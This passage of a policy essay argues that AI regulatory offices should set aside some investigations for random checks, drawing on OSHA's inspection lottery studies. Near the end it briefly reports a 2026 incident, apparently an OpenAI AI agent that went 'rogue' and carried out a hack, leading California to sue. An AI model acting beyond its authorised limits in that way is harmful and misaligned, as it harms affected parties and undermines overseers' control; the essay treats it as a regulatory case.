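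Handling reports about a risk makes that risk less common, and a neglected risk gradually comes back. In the researchers' run of the model, security and alignment problems declined while problems with content moderation and user experience returned. Only ordinary users report those last two in the model, so once users lose interest, nobody else reports them. An office that relied only on incoming reports would therefore see fewer complaints while the problems were growing.

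Cebrian and colleagues assumed this loop rather than observing it. People whom an office ignores may instead complain more loudly or go to a newspaper. But the assumption is plausible enough to justify the simple precaution of telling people what happened to their reports, even if the office merged them with forty others. An office should also track how many reports each group sends and ask why when a group starts sending fewer.

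### Evidence from workplace inspections

No AI regulator has tested these policies on its own caseload. The best field evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which together with state agencies inspects less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces it oversees. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which OSHA chose some inspections by lottery.

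Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a target list. About 7,000 more went on a second list. Local offices usually couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists, so software selected some at random. Johnson and colleagues used 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010 to compare similar workplaces that differed only in whether they were selected. They estimate that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate that this was worth about $125,000 to society, or roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

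The researchers then calculated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other rules.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times |

OSHA had ranked workplaces by injuries per worker in a single year, two years earlier. One bad year can put a normally safe workplace on the list, and it may have fixed the problem by the time an inspector arrives. Averaging over four years filters out much of this noise. Part of the gain probably comes from the machine-learning models predicting the number of injuries rather than the rate, which favours large sites, where one visit protects more people.

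The simple four-year rule captures most of the benefit. Conversable Economist concludes that regulators might use machine learning to find out how much they could improve, then look for a rule they can explain that achieves most of that improvement. This seems like good advice for AI offices too, since a company will want to know why investigators chose its case. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, also accepts that opaque algorithms raise concerns about fairness.

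### How far the OSHA results go

The 9% is less certain than it looks. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, describes an earlier analysis that followed the researchers' preregistered plan. That analysis found 3% fewer serious injuries at workplaces the lottery had chosen (p = 0.07), which the funder calls highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The later figure is larger partly because it accounts for imperfect compliance with the lottery. Within five years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others.

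Even the funder's lower estimate, 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, would be worth about 13 times the cost. So there is still a good case for inspecting, but the exact multiples in the table deserve less confidence. Nobody has tried the alternative rules, so the researchers used records of how similar workplaces responded to estimate what those rules would have achieved.

The injury data came from the employers. OSHA audited a random sample of their records and found little misreporting, though employers tend to record amputations more reliably than slow-developing conditions such as hearing loss. An AI office that relies on developers' reports would probably have the same gap, with good records of break-ins and almost none of growing dependence on chatbots.

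The largest difference from AI is that workplaces didn't seem to react to the threat of an inspection. OSHA was about 30 percentage points more likely to inspect workplaces just above the cutoff for its list than those just below. But among workplaces that weren't inspected, injuries were no lower just above the cutoff than just below it, and Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers underreported injuries to stay under it. Employers had little chance to do so, because the cutoffs changed every year and OSHA didn't tell anyone they were on the list until an inspector arrived. A few large AI developers, each with staff who follow the regulator closely, would surely pay more attention.

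The results carry over best to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and insurers. There are thousands of them, many of their errors are ordinary malfunctions, and a regulator could choose organisations at random for audits and count the errors afterwards.

### Why looking only where harm turned up keeps errors alive

A more basic limit of OSHA's list was that a workplace could get on it only through its recorded injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argued that inspectors therefore visited many firms that were following the rules, while missing grave dangers elsewhere.

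An AI office can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it investigates four complaints about medical AI, finds nothing serious and moves its staff to fraud. They then find fraud, which seems to confirm the decision, while the office learns nothing more about medicine. Even if half of all medical complaints were serious, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four was, and with dozens of types of complaint, a few such mistakes are likely. The office corrects an overestimate when its investigators keep finding less than they expected, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because nobody is investigating those complaints anymore.

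The way an office measures success can make this worse. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax authority audits many people on low incomes because computers make their errors easy to prove, even though there is little money to recover. Auditing ten very rich people might turn up nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth. An AI office that judged its investigators by the share of cases they confirm would push them towards obvious, minor violations.

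### Reserving a tenth for random checks

An office can find these errors by investigating some reports at random, whatever their score. These checks have a different purpose from the random inspections at airports, which were meant to stop attackers from predicting where the police would be.

Suppose an office can investigate 100 reports a month and receives at least 200 about fraud and at least 200 about medical AI. It knows that 30% of the fraud reports are serious and believes, based on little evidence, that only 5% of the medical ones are. If it investigates only fraud reports, it finds 30 serious cases a month, or 360 a year. It could instead reserve ten investigations a month for randomly chosen medical reports.

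| | Medical reports 5% serious | Medical reports 50% serious |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on fraud | 360 cases a year | 360 cases a year |
| A tenth on random medical checks | 330 | 560 |

If the office was right about medicine, it finds 27.5 serious cases a month instead of 30, or 30 fewer over the year. If the true figure is 50%, it finds 32 in the first month (27 in fraud and 5 in medicine). It then puts 90 investigations into medicine, keeps ten for random checks on fraud, and finds 48 a month for the rest of the year. The random checks raise the expected number of serious cases found if there is more than about a 13% chance that the office has underestimated medicine this badly.

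Ten checks in the first month would be enough to tell whether half the medical reports are serious or only a twentieth. The office would have a 95% chance of finding at least three serious reports if half were serious, and a 1% chance if a twentieth were. It could do the checks for a month or two, stop if they found little, and start again when developers released new models. It would then lose far fewer than 30 cases a year to the checks.

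Smaller errors are harder to detect, and a tenth is too little to cover a long list well. If the office spread its 120 checks a year evenly over the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, each would get five. In a subdomain where 10% of reports were serious, five checks would have a 59% chance of finding none of them. The office would do better to concentrate its checks on a few neglected areas each quarter and then rotate to others.

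The office also has to choose the cases by an actual lottery, since staff who pick "random" reports themselves will tend to choose interesting ones. It should keep the lottery results separate from those of its ordinary investigations, because only the lottery shows how common serious harm is among all the reports in a pile.

None of this reveals harm that nobody reports. To find such harm, an office needs samples from outside the reports it receives, as OSHA had when it audited employers' injury records. It could ask a developer for a random sample of fifty monitoring alerts that the developer's staff had dismissed, or check a hospital's transcripts against the recordings.

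### Signs that the division is failing

Serious incidents in domains with no staff are the most visible sign that the priorities are wrong. The Hugging Face hack came out of a developer's own testing, which none of the main lists treated as a separate danger. One such surprise is weak evidence, since any short list will miss something, but several in a year, or two of the same kind, should prompt a change. Incidents can't be the only guide, though. A well-staffed domain may have few of them because its staff are preventing them, and cutting its budget would then be a mistake.

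Another sign is testing that never changes a decision. If an institute runs 40 tests in a year and each has even a 10% chance of changing a release, a safeguard or a budget, the chance that none will is only about 1.5%. An institute whose tests change nothing all year is probably running tests whose results everyone knows in advance, or sending results to people who can't act on them. Cheap tests that serve as alarms are an exception, because they may be worth keeping even if they have never gone off, as a smoke detector is.

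Budgets that never change are suspicious in a field that moves this fast. METR found in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It would be a coincidence if the best division of staff stayed the same through that much change. More likely, each team is defending what it already has, as American states did with their homeland security grants.

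The random checks are the most direct test of the scoring. If they turn up serious cases about as often as the prioritised investigations do, the scoring isn't working, and the office might as well choose every case at random until it has a better score.

### Who should review the division, and when

California revised its approach to AI in 2026 mostly in response to events. A month after the hack, OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October and sued it in November (LAist, *California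 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Two days after LAist's story on the lawsuit, the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Four months is quick for a government. But it took a famous incident to start the process, and harms that build up slowly may never produce one. Regular reviews provide a chance to consider those harms too.

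The staff who sort reports could check their scores monthly against what investigators found, because this needs no one's permission and errors pile up quickly. Managers could move people between domains every quarter. More frequent moves would waste time, since a fraud investigator can't become a useful biosecurity analyst in a few weeks, and waiting a full year would let models get much further ahead. The list of domains probably needs a full review only once a year, plus an extra one within a few weeks of any serious incident that the list doesn't cover.

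The heads of the domain teams should give evidence at the quarterly and annual reviews but shouldn't control them, since each has a budget to protect. The annual review also needs outsiders who can see the results of the random checks, including people who deal with harms the office doesn't budget for, such as hospital regulators or consumer groups. Independent experts on advanced AI are hard to find. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the incident reports. Reviewers should at least declare such ties, and the office could borrow some reviewers from another country's institute.

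Reviewers also need the power to move staff. An office could let them reassign up to a tenth of its staff each quarter without further approval, while larger changes would go to whoever sets the budget. At each review, they should write down what they expect to find by the next one if staff are divided correctly, for example no more than two serious cases in thirty random checks of medical complaints. If the checks then find eight, the team that loses staff will find it harder to argue that everyone expected that result.
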